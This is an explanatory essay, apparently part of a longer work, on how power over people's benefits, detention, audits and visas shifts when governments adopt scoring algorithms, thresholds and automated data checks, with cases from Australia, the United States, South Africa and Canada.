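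Department officials had been discussing the first of these recommendations a year earlier. In the email that mentioned the missing regression equations, the official argued that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The official and the Ombudsman were using the term in different senses. An expert who has a regression equation can easily follow it, unlike the internal workings of a large neural network. But if the department doesn't release the equation, it is as opaque to an applicant as a neural network.

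The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report and eleven months after the algorithm began to set people's funding. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could reproduce assessment results from it. Reproducibility is a sensible standard, because someone who can reproduce a result can also see which answer would have changed it. Assessors could do the same, so full publication would also make it easier for them to aim for a particular level.

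The investigation found that the department's administration of the system was unreasonable. It did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct, or how often people received a wrong one. The algorithm could therefore be more accurate on average than the assessors it overruled, and the department could still have acted unreasonably by leaving nobody able to correct its errors.

### Who would hold a new override?

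The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision if the algorithm's result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The Senate had already passed a similar bill on 2 July 2026, introduced by the opposition senator Anne Ruston and co-sponsored by the Greens and Pocock. The bill would let qualified assessors vary the result if, in their clinical judgment, it was wrong, and would require decision notices to explain how the tool had been used. Only the governing Labor Party voted against it, but it also had to pass the House of Representatives to become law.

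The aged-care minister, Sam Rae, said the bill would cost "in the order of $6 to $11 billion" and make older people wait around five months longer for care. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls both claims unsubstantiated. Waits were already long. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait was 53.5 days. The cost estimate is hard to reconcile with the minister's other argument, that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". If that is true, an override should cost little unless assessors also used it for many people whose results were right. The estimate makes sense only if the government expected this, in which case removing the override was a way to control spending as well as to treat similar people alike.

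On the morning of the Senate vote, Rae promised a different solution. A delegate who disagreed with a result would be able to refer the case to the department's most senior official, the Secretary, who as System Governor could then use their own discretion. Ruston replied that this "mechanism" might arrive in a few months, whereas her bill would put the override into law immediately. The government now expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027.

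Power moved from assessors to the ministers who decided that assessors should not have the last word, and to the department staff and experts who decided how much each answer should count. No front-line official gained power as prosecutors were supposed to when judges lost it. The best measure of what assessors lost would be how often they changed the tool's result while they still could, and how much money those changes involved, but officials could not tell the Senate how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's results.

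If the January 2027 route follows the minister's outline, discretion over individual cases will return, but at the top of the department. A delegate could not raise an older person's funding, but would decide whether to ask the Secretary to do it. An American prosecutor has a similar role when deciding whether to file a 5K1 motion, which asks a judge to give a lower sentence to a defendant who has cooperated.

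## How much power lies in setting the threshold and the goal?

In Australia, the government took away the assessors' power to overrule the algorithm. Designers can also alter thousands of results without changing anyone's formal powers, by moving the threshold for, say, a fraud check. They can alter even more by choosing a different goal for the system.

### The price of one missed case

Suppose a benefits agency has a model that estimates the probability, *p*, that a claimant is ineligible. The agency can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag an eligible person, at a cost of C, or it can miss an ineligible one, at a cost of M. If it flags a claim, it has a 1 − *p* chance of being wrong, so the average cost is (1 − *p*) × C. If it leaves the claim alone, the average cost is *p* × M. Flagging is the cheaper choice when *p* × M is greater than (1 − *p*) × C, which rearranges to:

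**p > C ÷ (C + M)**

The right-hand side is the threshold. It is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, if wrongly flagging someone is four times as bad as missing someone.

By the same formula, an agency that sets a threshold of *t* is acting as if one missed case were as bad as (1 − *t*) ÷ *t* wrongful flags, even if nobody there has discussed that trade-off.

A hypothetical model with accurate probabilities scores 100,000 claims. It gives 60,000 of them a 0.1 probability of being ineligible, 20,000 a 0.4 probability, 12,000 a 0.6 probability and 8,000 a 0.9 probability. In total, 28,400 of the claims are ineligible.

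| Threshold | Claims flagged | Eligible people flagged | Ineligible people missed | Wrongful flags treated as equal to one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8,000 | 800 | 21,200 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 5,600 | 14,000 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 40,000 | 17,600 | 6,000 | 2.3 |

The model and the claimants are the same in every row. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 also flags the 20,000 claims with a probability of 0.4. The agency catches 8,000 more ineligible people and flags 12,000 more eligible ones, or one and a half wrongful flags for each extra catch. A data scientist can report that ratio but has no technical way to decide whether it is acceptable. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, likewise treats the choice of threshold as normative rather than empirical.

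The usual measures of a model's quality don't settle the choice of threshold either. In this example the agency classifies 78% of claims correctly at a threshold of 0.8, 80% at 0.5 and 76% at 0.3. These accuracy rates are similar, although the last threshold flags 22 times as many eligible people as the first, since accuracy counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Accuracy can also mislead when one outcome is rare. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, if fewer than 5% of people who are arrested go on to reoffend, a model that always predicts good behaviour is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers often prefer a measure called the area under the curve, which shows how well a model separates the two groups across all possible thresholds. It is useful for comparing models, but an agency can't use it to choose a threshold because it covers all of them at once.

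The formula needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 40 in every 100 people given a 0.4 really are ineligible. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few studies of criminal risk tools report calibration. If only 40% of the 12,000 people given a 0.6 were really ineligible, an agency with a threshold of 0.5 would flag all of them, although under its own threshold it should flag none.

C and M are also hard to measure, and they fall on different people. A missed case costs the agency money. Most of the harm from a wrongful flag falls on the claimant, who may have to find old payslips or go without money, so an official who looks only at the accounts will tend to set the threshold too low. C also depends on what the agency does with a flag. An agency might reasonably use a threshold of 0.3 to decide whom to telephone. If it later starts suspending payments at the same score, a wrongful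 flag does far more harm, and the threshold is no longer justified.

Many agencies probably never estimate either cost. They may start from the number of cases their staff can handle, or the number a politician has asked for, and work back to a score. In the example, an agency with enough staff for 20,000 checks would arrive at a threshold of about 0.5 without deliberately making the judgment that goes with it.

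### Virginia's 25 percent

Virginia's legislature started from a target of this kind in 1994, when it abolished parole and told a new sentencing commission to build a tool that would predict which felons were likely to threaten public safety. The Code of Virginia's *§ 17.1-803. Powers and duties* required the commission to apply the tool to felons whose crimes were not on a list of mostly violent offenses, and to determine whether it was feasible to place 25% of them in alternative sanctions. If the commission found this feasible, the 25% goal would become part of the state's sentencing guidelines. If not, the commission had to report this to the legislature, the governor and the chief justice by December 1995.

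The legislature therefore chose the share before anyone had built the tool. That choice largely determined the cut-off, which is the score below which a quarter of the offenders fall. The commission's statisticians still decided which facts should count and by how much. They could also have rejected the target, because the statute told them to have "due regard for public safety needs", but nobody had to specify how much risk the state would accept.

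A fixed share can hide large changes in the risk the state accepts. Suppose the state keeps the lowest-risk quarter of offenders out of prison, and the riskiest of them has a 15% chance of reoffending. Leaving aside other reasons for punishment, the state is treating one missed reoffender as equal to between five and six people imprisoned unnecessarily. If a later group of offenders is more dangerous, and the riskiest person in its lowest quarter has a 30% chance, the state is treating one missed reoffender as equal to little more than two people imprisoned unnecessarily, even though the target hasn't changed.

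Pilot courts began using the tool in 1997 for felony larceny, fraud and drug cases, and it was extended across the state in July 2002. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes the National Center for State Courts' evaluation of the pilot as independent, though the title page of the resulting study, *Offender Risk Assessment in Virginia* (Ostrom, Kleiman and colleagues, 2002), names the commission as a partner. The study included a benefit-cost analysis, the closest anyone in these cases came to estimating C and M, but it came several years after the target was chosen. After a new study of reoffending between 2010 and 2012, the commission recommended replacing the tool with two, one for drug offenders and one for larceny and fraud.

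In the 2025 fiscal year, courts were still using the system. They sent in risk assessments for 4,225 eligible offenders, and the tools recommended an alternative for 49% of them, almost twice the original target. Judges agreed in about half of those cases, so 24% of all assessed offenders received an alternative, close to the legislature's 25%. This may be a coincidence, because the people assessed today are not quite the group described in the statute. Even so, a target for recommendations and a target for results can differ by a factor of two.

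The statute also lists local jail among the alternative sanctions. In about a third of the cases where judges followed a recommendation for an alternative, the offender went to a local jail for less than a year instead of to a state prison. These cases therefore count towards the goal, although the commission describes the tool's purpose as diverting people from both prison and jail.

This was an unusually open way to set a threshold. Elected legislators wrote the target into a statute. The commission that carries it out has 18 members, most of them chosen by the chief justice, the governor and the legislature, and it publishes the results every year. But prosecutors keep some control over who benefits. The tools do not apply to anyone who must receive a mandatory minimum, so a prosecutor can keep a low-risk offender from being assessed by filing a charge that carries one.

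### The immigration detention tool

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed the "release" recommendation from its Risk Classification Assessment, a tool with a much less public history. ICE has used the software since 2012 to help decide whether to detain people while it tries to deport them. The software scores each person separately on danger to the public and risk of absconding, and combines the two scores into a recommendation. A supervisor accepts or changes it.

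The scoring rules became public only because a group of academics sued for them. Evans and Koulish (2020) recount in *Manipulating Risk* that they and their colleagues asked for the rules in 2014, and that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, replied that it had no such records. The department agreed to release them in a settlement signed in January 2017, the day before President Trump first took office. Evans and Koulish strongly criticize the tool and consider it unconstitutional, but the scores and thresholds they published come from the department's files.

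ICE's tool at first classed anyone with a public safety score of up to 4 as low risk. In January 2014, ICE lowered the limit to 3. Two traffic offences within the past five years added up to 4 points, so a driver with that record moved from low risk to medium. The tool had recommended release for such drivers if strong family ties gave them a low flight score, but now it left the decision to a supervisor. Thirteen months later, ICE stopped giving points for most traffic offences, which made a driver with the same record low risk again.

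Some of the 2014 changes were more lenient. ICE gave family ties more weight, for instance, and began to recommend release for people with a low public safety score and a medium flight risk. In a memo, ICE told field offices that the new scoring would match "the actual Detain/Release decisions" that staff were already making, and so reduce overrides. Supervisors had often detained people with criminal records whom the tool rated as low risk, and headquarters responded by changing the scoring so that more of them were rated as medium risk.

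This complicates the idea that designers take discretion from front-line officials. The designers controlled the numbers, but they set them by copying what front-line officials already did. Copying can be sensible if the officials know something that the tool leaves out, but Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had checked whether they did. The agency did not base the change on evidence that people it had rated as low risk went on to commit crimes. When the researchers asked for the data behind the scores, they received nothing that explained how the scores were set.

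In February 2015, ICE changed the goal of its flight score to match President Obama's new deportation priorities, which included people who had recently crossed the border. Entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points, and a score of 9 was enough to count as a high flight risk. ICE also removed several of the older signs of whether someone would abscond, such as having a lawyer or having fled before. The score now mostly measured how much the government wanted to deport a person, although recent arrivals may well have fewer ties to the country. A government may decide to concentrate on recent arrivals, but supervisors still saw the score labelled as flight risk. In the same month, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) reported that the tool was not effective in determining whom to release.

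The Trump administration went further in June 2017, when ICE stopped the tool from recommending release for anyone, however low their score. In the formula, an agency would choose that threshold if it gave no weight to wrongly detaining someone. The comparison slightly overstates the change, because the tool could still pass a case to an officer without recommending detention, as an ICE spokesman told the reporter of Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. ICE said it made the change to bring the tool into line with the president's executive order on border security and immigration enforcement, according to Defense One's *DHS Alters Immigrant ‘Risk-Assessment System’ to Recommend Detention Every Time* (2018). Reuters reported the change in June 2018, about a year after ICE made it.

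The change was sudden enough for Hausman (2025) to compare decisions before and after it in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*. Releases fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. Officers and supervisors had the same legal powers throughout, so the loss of the recommendation alone appears to have caused the fall.

The fall was steeper in New York, but its cause is less clear. A court declaration filed by lawyers for detained immigrants and published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) reports that ICE's New York office released about 16% of people before 6 June 2017 and set a bond for another 13%. Over about the next two years, it released fewer than 2% and set a bond in only four cases. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a report on the same office, found that officers there began departing from the tool in February 2017, four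 months before ICE changed it. The new setting therefore partly made official what staff had already started doing on their own.

ICE still had the tool in 2024, but used it unevenly. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* (2024) summarises an inspector general's report which found that ICE had not assessed 33% of the people it detained. The inspector general also recommended that ICE put a particular office in charge of managing and overseeing the tool. The need for this recommendation twelve years after the launch suggests that responsibility for the settings was unclear even inside the agency.

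Legal changes have since made the risk score less important. In a July 2025 memo, ICE took the position that all "applicants for admission", which it says include people who crossed the border unlawfully, must stay in detention without a bond hearing. The memo, reproduced in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE Issues Memo Eliminating Bond Hearings for Undocumented Immigrants*, allows release only through parole, a discretionary permission to enter the country temporarily, so a low score can do little to help the people it covers get released. The Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether the policy is lawful, as CBS News' *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy* (2026) reported in October.

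Lawyers have also tried to restore individual decisions in New York, where a 2022 settlement required ICE to make them. The immigrants' lawyers told the court in March 2025 that ICE had broken the agreement, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). They said ICE had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025. Most of that period fell under President Biden, so the practice outlasted the administration that had removed the recommendation.

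### What should a tax audit maximise?

Moving a threshold changes how many people a system selects but not how it ranks them, while changing the goal can reorder the whole list. Suppose a tax agency has time for one audit. Taxpayer A has a 90% chance of owing an extra $1,000, and taxpayer B has a 30% chance of owing an extra $20,000. The agency should choose A if it wants to avoid audits that find nothing, but B if it wants to recover the most money, because B owes an extra $6,000 on average and A owes $900.

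Hadi Elzayn and colleagues showed the effect this choice can have in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), a study of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS does not ask taxpayers for their race, so the researchers estimated it from names and places of residence. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low incomes. Differences in how often people claimed the credit did not explain the gap, because the IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants.

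Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing claimants to audit. A model designed to find the most underreported tax did not select Black claimants at higher rates. Their selection rate tended to rise when the goal was to minimise the share of audits that found nothing, or to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. None of these models used race. The largest underreported sums tended to be on more complicated returns, often with business income, and the people who filed those returns were less likely to be Black.

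Officials could publicly defend the goals that widened the gap. An audit that finds nothing has burdened an honest taxpayer, so an agency that tries to avoid such audits is giving weight to C. Checking a credit by post is also much cheaper than examining a business's accounts, and Congress has pressed the IRS for years to reduce wrongly paid credits. But officials had to weigh these reasons against lost revenue and unequal treatment, and taxpayers had no way to know that anyone had made that choice.

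IRS officials set the goal, under the agency's general power to administer the tax laws. Federal law lets the agency keep its standards for selecting returns to audit secret if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. There is a good reason for this secrecy, since a taxpayer who knew exactly which returns the model selects could make their own return look different. That reason applies less to the goal, because a taxpayer who knew only that the IRS wants to recover the most money would not know how to escape an audit.

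The study had consequences. In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's own initial findings supported the study's conclusion about Black taxpayers. That September, Werfel said the IRS would substantially reduce audits focused on the credit and was changing how it selected them. Because the IRS can keep its selection standards secret, outsiders can test that promise only by getting access to the tax records and measuring who is audited, as Elzayn and colleagues did.

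### Speed cameras and Medicare reviews

Chicago chose its speed-camera threshold publicly. The cameras had ticketed drivers going at least 10 miles per hour over the limit. In March 2021 the city lowered the threshold to 6, with a $35 fine for drivers less than 11 over. Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed the change in the city's budget, state law permitted it, and the city council approved it. Opponents accused her of using the cameras to raise money, while she defended the lower threshold as a safety measure. In July 2022 the council voted 26 to 18 against going back to 10.

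This threshold differs from the one in the formula because a camera measures speed instead of predicting it. Barring a faulty reading, everyone who gets a ticket was speeding, so C is the harm of punishing an offence that may be too minor to deserve it. People could argue about that without technical knowledge, and the threshold was simple enough for a council to vote on.

An agency can also influence a threshold without choosing it, by how it pays a contractor. In January 2026, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, started a pilot called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI and other software to review requests for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators, and earn a share of the spending their reviews avoid. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the programme, set these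 terms under its legal power to test new ways of paying for care and published them in 2025.

The formula shows why critics worry about the payment. Suppose a treatment costs $10,000, and Medicare considers wrongly refusing it exactly as bad as wrongly paying for it. Medicare would want to refuse it only when it is more likely than not to be unnecessary, a threshold of 0.5. A contractor that keeps a tenth of the savings loses $1,000 by approving an unnecessary treatment. If a wrongful refusal costs the contractor only $250 in penalties and extra work, its best threshold is 250 ÷ (250 + 1,000), or 0.2, so it would gain by refusing treatments that have up to an 80% chance of being necessary.

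Those figures are invented. The pilot, which is due to run until the end of 2031, has safeguards that should raise the contractors' threshold. Medicare adjusts their payments for the quality of their reviews, its existing coverage rules still apply, a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse, and patients can appeal. Whether this is enough depends on how much a wrongful refusal costs the companies, which depends on how often patients and doctors challenge one.

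## How much power lies in choosing and entering the data?

A threshold can only sort people by the information it receives, and several people influence that information before any score exists. Designers choose which records a system learns from or checks people against. If no record measures what matters under the law, they also choose a proxy. A front-line official often then enters the facts of each case, as in Australian aged care.

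### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns each fortnight, so someone who has no work in June can get help even if they earned well in March. People on benefits report their earnings to the government as they go, while employers separately tell the tax office how much each person earned over a longer period, often a whole year. The two figures often differ. According to the official inquiry's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), compliance officers at the Department of Human Services used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files each year. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give details of each payment. The department might raise a debt only after this review.

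Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, cut out most of this work. The department asked people to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights it covered and treated the result as the person's earnings.

A simplified example shows how this creates a false debt. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and then earns $2,000 in each of the next 13, or $26,000 for the year. While out of work, she correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100.

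| For each fortnight out of work | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to $5,850. The department added a 10% penalty, which brings the bill to $6,435, although the woman owes nothing.

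If she had instead earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hidden it while she was on benefits, she really would have been overpaid by $5,850, and the tax office would have held the same figure of $26,000. No method of processing that annual total can distinguish the two cases. That requires payslips or bank records, which the compliance officers used to look for and the software did not.

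### Who chose averaging?

The idea came from officials well below the minister. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), compliance staff at Human Services wrote and approved a minute in June 2014 that proposed using the tax data to decide what people were entitled to. Its author acknowledged that departmental policy allowed averaging only as a last resort, and hoped to change that policy through the government's deregulation programme. The staff had a practical motive, because the tax data had produced mismatches for 260,000 people in 2013–14 and the department could review about 30,000 of them by the old method.

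That November, a policy official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that the resulting debts could be wrong. The same month, Human Services tried the method on records from 2010–11 and found an overpayment in 94% of cases. That high rate doesn't show that the method was sound, because averaging irregular earnings can produce debts that people don't owe. Another internal analysis, covering three years of records, found that debts were 13.06% higher when the department averaged people's income.

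In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, agreed that officials should develop the plan and the legal change that Social Services had said it needed. The version sent to Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee in March did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was required. The committee approved it as part of a package the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services staff while they prepared the Cabinet submission. It made a similar finding against Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, for misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

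Cabinet's approval of Robodebt gave ministers little control over the method, because the document they approved left the method out. Officials found a stand-in for fortnightly income that would meet the ministers' goal of saving money. The royal commission's preface criticised how far public servants had gone "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

Compliance officers had sometimes used averaging before Robodebt, often after the person agreed that the figure reflected what they had really earned. Robodebt's designers took over the officers' judgment about when averaging was fair and replaced it with a rule that applied whenever better information was missing. The designers gained more power than the officers lost, so this was more than the transfer that the hydraulic thesis would predict. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker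 that a debt existed. No compliance officer had ever had the lawful power to raise a debt on that basis alone.

### The people who had to supply the payslips

Robodebt also shifted the job of gathering evidence from compliance officers to the people accused of owing money, who had to account for earnings from as long as five years before. Some employers had since gone out of business. At least when the scheme began, the department was telling people on its website that they needed to keep payslips for only six months.

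Department staff made it hard to talk to anyone about this by deliberately leaving the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters, to push people towards the online system. The 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the designers could have predicted that averaging would become the usual method instead of a last resort. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online stage.

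When some people appealed, members of the tribunal that heard benefit cases set aside several debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department could have corrected the rule for everyone, but it chose to correct only those cases and keep averaging other people's income. This was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions.

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another $1.751 billion. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in July 2023. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that Cabinet ministers who receive the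 proposal also receive any legal advice on that question. The government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process.

### Which record wins in South Africa?

South Africa's government wrote its choice of data for the Social Relief of Distress grant into regulations, which made that choice much easier to challenge than the one Robodebt's designers hid. The grant began in May 2020 as an emergency pandemic payment for adults with no other means of support. It is now worth R370 a month, about US$23.

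People apply online, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks their details against other organisations' records. Twala (2025), the High Court judge who heard a challenge to the scheme in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, listed the main sources, which include the Home Affairs department, the unemployment insurance fund, the student financial aid scheme, the tax authority and banks. Under regulations from April 2022, the bank check prevailed if it conflicted with a government database.

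A caseworker who found such a conflict could ask the applicant about it. The regulations instead resolved it the same way for everyone, by treating money that arrives in a bank account as income. A deposit may be a loan or someone else's money, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). For example, an unemployed woman's brother might send her R700 to buy school shoes for his children. That is more than the R624 monthly limit the rules later set for insufficient means, so she could fail the check and be refused the grant even though she has no money of her own. GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is "simply unaffordable" says Treasury* reports that the process has often excluded people who occasionally receive help from friends or relatives.

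She could not have used an appeal to explain the deposit either. Since August 2021, the rules had barred new evidence in appeals, so the reviewer would look at the same information as before. In court, the government's lawyers conceded that this process was too narrow.

When the 2022 regulations were introduced, grant approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April. Applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million. About 69% of applications succeeded in each month, so approvals fell in proportion to applications, and the drop is not clear evidence that the bank check excluded people. The same regulations allowed people to apply only online and cut the income limit from R595 to R350, and either change could have kept people from applying. The figures cannot show how many eligible people the bank check wrongly refused.

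The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, brought the case. They wanted "income" to mean money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, which would have excluded the brother's R700. In January 2025 Twala ruled largely in their favour and declared several regulations invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people*, reports that Twala saw an ulterior purpose in the system's design. The institute says the judgment rebuked the National Treasury for imposing unlawful requirements on applicants to hold down spending. Its summary may favour its own side, but it suggests that the Treasury had considerable influence over data rules that looked technical.

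The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, it warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (GroundUp, *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November, when Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the Department of Social Development was waiting for the ruling before finalising its policy on basic income support.

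This South African grant shows how much depends on a rule about which of two records to believe. Whoever wrote the rule made that choice once for millions of people, and no official who met an applicant could revisit it. The grant had digital checks from the start, though, so it is not a clear example of discretion moving away from caseworkers.

### What the police write down in San Francisco

Designers can also give power to a front-line official by making the system rely on what that official enters. In San Francisco, a tool called the Public Safety Assessment recommends how closely to supervise arrested people until their cases finish. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, developed the tool, and more than 40 places in the United States have adopted it. In *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, Lum, Boudin and Price (2020) studied how far its recommendations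 depended on the charges police chose when booking someone into jail.

The tool first scores how likely a person is to miss a court date and how likely they are to be arrested again, based mostly on their age and record. A grid turns these two scores into one of four recommendations, from release without active supervision to no release. Some booking charges, such as robbery, lead to the strictest recommendation whatever the scores. Others, such as arson, raise the grid's recommendation by one level.

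For example, a man who scores 2 out of 6 for missing court and 3 out of 6 for a new arrest starts at the lowest level of supervision. If the police book him for robbery, the tool recommends against releasing him. If they book him for theft and the tool has not flagged him as likely to be violent, he stays at the lowest level. The arresting officer's choice of charge can therefore put the same man, with the same record, at either the top or the bottom of the scale.

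Lum and colleagues report that the police face almost no oversight when they choose a booking charge. An officer who finds one illegal gun could book the person for three. The district attorney's office is supposed to correct inflated charges, but it takes about 48 hours to decide what to file, and the tool's report is due within 24. The designers accepted the police charge because waiting for the prosecutor would have kept low-risk people in jail longer.

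The study used 1,916 assessments from a trial of the tool in 2016 and 2017. The researchers wrote a program that reproduced the tool's final recommendation in 97.4% of cases. They then ran it again for the cases that had finished, using only the charges that ended in a conviction. In 27.4% of cases, the booking charges had led to a stricter recommendation than the conviction charges would have. The booking charges triggered the automatic recommendation against release for 29.4% of people, compared with 8.7% for the conviction charges alone.

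Unproven charges triggered that automatic step more often for Black people (24.5%) than for others (18.1%), but they raised the final recommendation about equally often (27.2% and 27.5%). Black people's scores had more often already put them at or near the strictest level, which left less room for a charge to raise the recommendation. A city that changed its grid to recommend release more often could therefore create a racial gap in the effect of police charges.

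The 27.4% does not measure how often the police exaggerated, because a prosecutor may drop a well-founded charge as part of a plea bargain, and a jury may acquit someone who committed the crime. The figure can also miss inflated charges, because such a charge may keep someone in jail, and people held in jail are more likely to plead guilty. The study had no data on what judges did with the recommendations. Its sample came from the public defender's office, where Boudin worked, and that office had an interest in showing that the police overcharge people.

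Choosing a booking charge resembles fact bargaining in federal sentencing, because in both cases someone other than the judge supplies a fact that carries a fixed consequence. But fact bargaining usually needs two lawyers to agree, and the defendant gets something in return. A police officer can choose the booking charge alone, before the defendant can dispute it. The charge's effect on the recommendation is also harder to see. A judge who reads "robbery" on a police form may wonder whether the charge will last, but may trust a risk tool's advice against release without realising it rests on that charge.

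The San Francisco study shows that police have an opportunity to influence the tool through the charges they choose, and that the charge often matters. It doesn't show that they chose charges for that purpose. Lum and colleagues raise it as a possibility and suggest checking whether officers start to choose the more serious of two similar charges more often. Tuttle's findings on crack cocaine weights are better evidence that officials adjust an input to get a result.

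Designers can reduce that opportunity. Arnold Ventures later revised the tool so that the booking charge no longer leads automatically to the strictest recommendation. It moved such adjustments into additional guidance that each jurisdiction can write for itself. San Francisco was still using the old version when the study appeared. The police officer's power over the recommendation therefore depends on how much weight others give the booking charge.

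### Sorting the files before an officer sees them

In Canada, data also determine which decisions an official makes. The immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications from overseas into tiers by complexity. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the department's published assessment of this system and an outside review by the National Research Council, a government research body. The software also decides that some applicants are eligible, and an officer then checks only whether there is another reason to keep them out, such as a security concern. Only officers may refuse an application.

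To protect officers' judgment, the department does not tell them which rules route files to them or what the results of the system's analysis were. An officer who knew that the software had classified an application as complicated might look for reasons to refuse it. Without that information, the officer has to judge the file on its contents. Officers keep full discretion over each file they receive, but someone else has decided which files those will be.

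That decision can change an applicant's chances of approval. For example, two applicants might have equally good cases, which an officer would find eligible 80% of the time. The software approves the first applicant's eligibility and sends the second to an officer. The first will pass this stage unless the officer doing the later checks reopens the question, while the second has a 20% chance of refusal. The routing rule has made a difference of 20 percentage points, even though the software refused nobody. If the software approves only people whom officers would almost never refuse, the difference is tiny. Outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth, because the department has published little about what information the system uses, how it defines the tiers or how the routing affects results.

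The system's model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. The National Research Council suggested trying more complex methods, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. That helps auditors with access to the tree, but not applicants who have never seen it. Das and colleagues found applicants on Reddit trying to work out the criteria from one another's results, for instance by asking whether a visa for the United States would speed up their applications. These posts are not a representative sample, and many complaints were about refusals and delays that may have been unrelated to the software.

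The reviewers also discussed how to handle the small share of refusals in the training data, which suggests that the model learned from officers' earlier decisions. If so, past officers still influence which applications get easier treatment, although present officers may not know how. Similarly, US immigration officials adjusted their detention tool to match the choices supervisors were already making. Designers decide whose past judgment the system copies, and for how long.

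*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, describes records such as enforcement logs and case notes as "frozen bureaucratic interpretations". The software treats these records as plain fact, but each one preserves what an official once thought worth writing down. The register, which the government first released in November 2025, listed 409 systems in 42 organisations. About 86% were for government staff rather than the public, and nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used.

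The study found that many of these systems leave the final decision to an official but influence what the official looks at first. One employment department tool highlights the details it classes as essential in applications to hire foreign workers. A border agency system searches 28 banks of personal data for matches to travellers and goods, then ranks and flags the matches. The study concludes that judgment has moved from the point of decision to "upstream moments of attention-setting". An officer can dismiss a flag but is unlikely to investigate a traveller the system never flagged.

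This conclusion rests on how departments describe their systems. The researchers did not watch officials at work, so they could not measure how much judgment had moved or how often officers ignored the flags. The register does not make clear whether a flag in the border system requires an officer to act or is only a suggestion.

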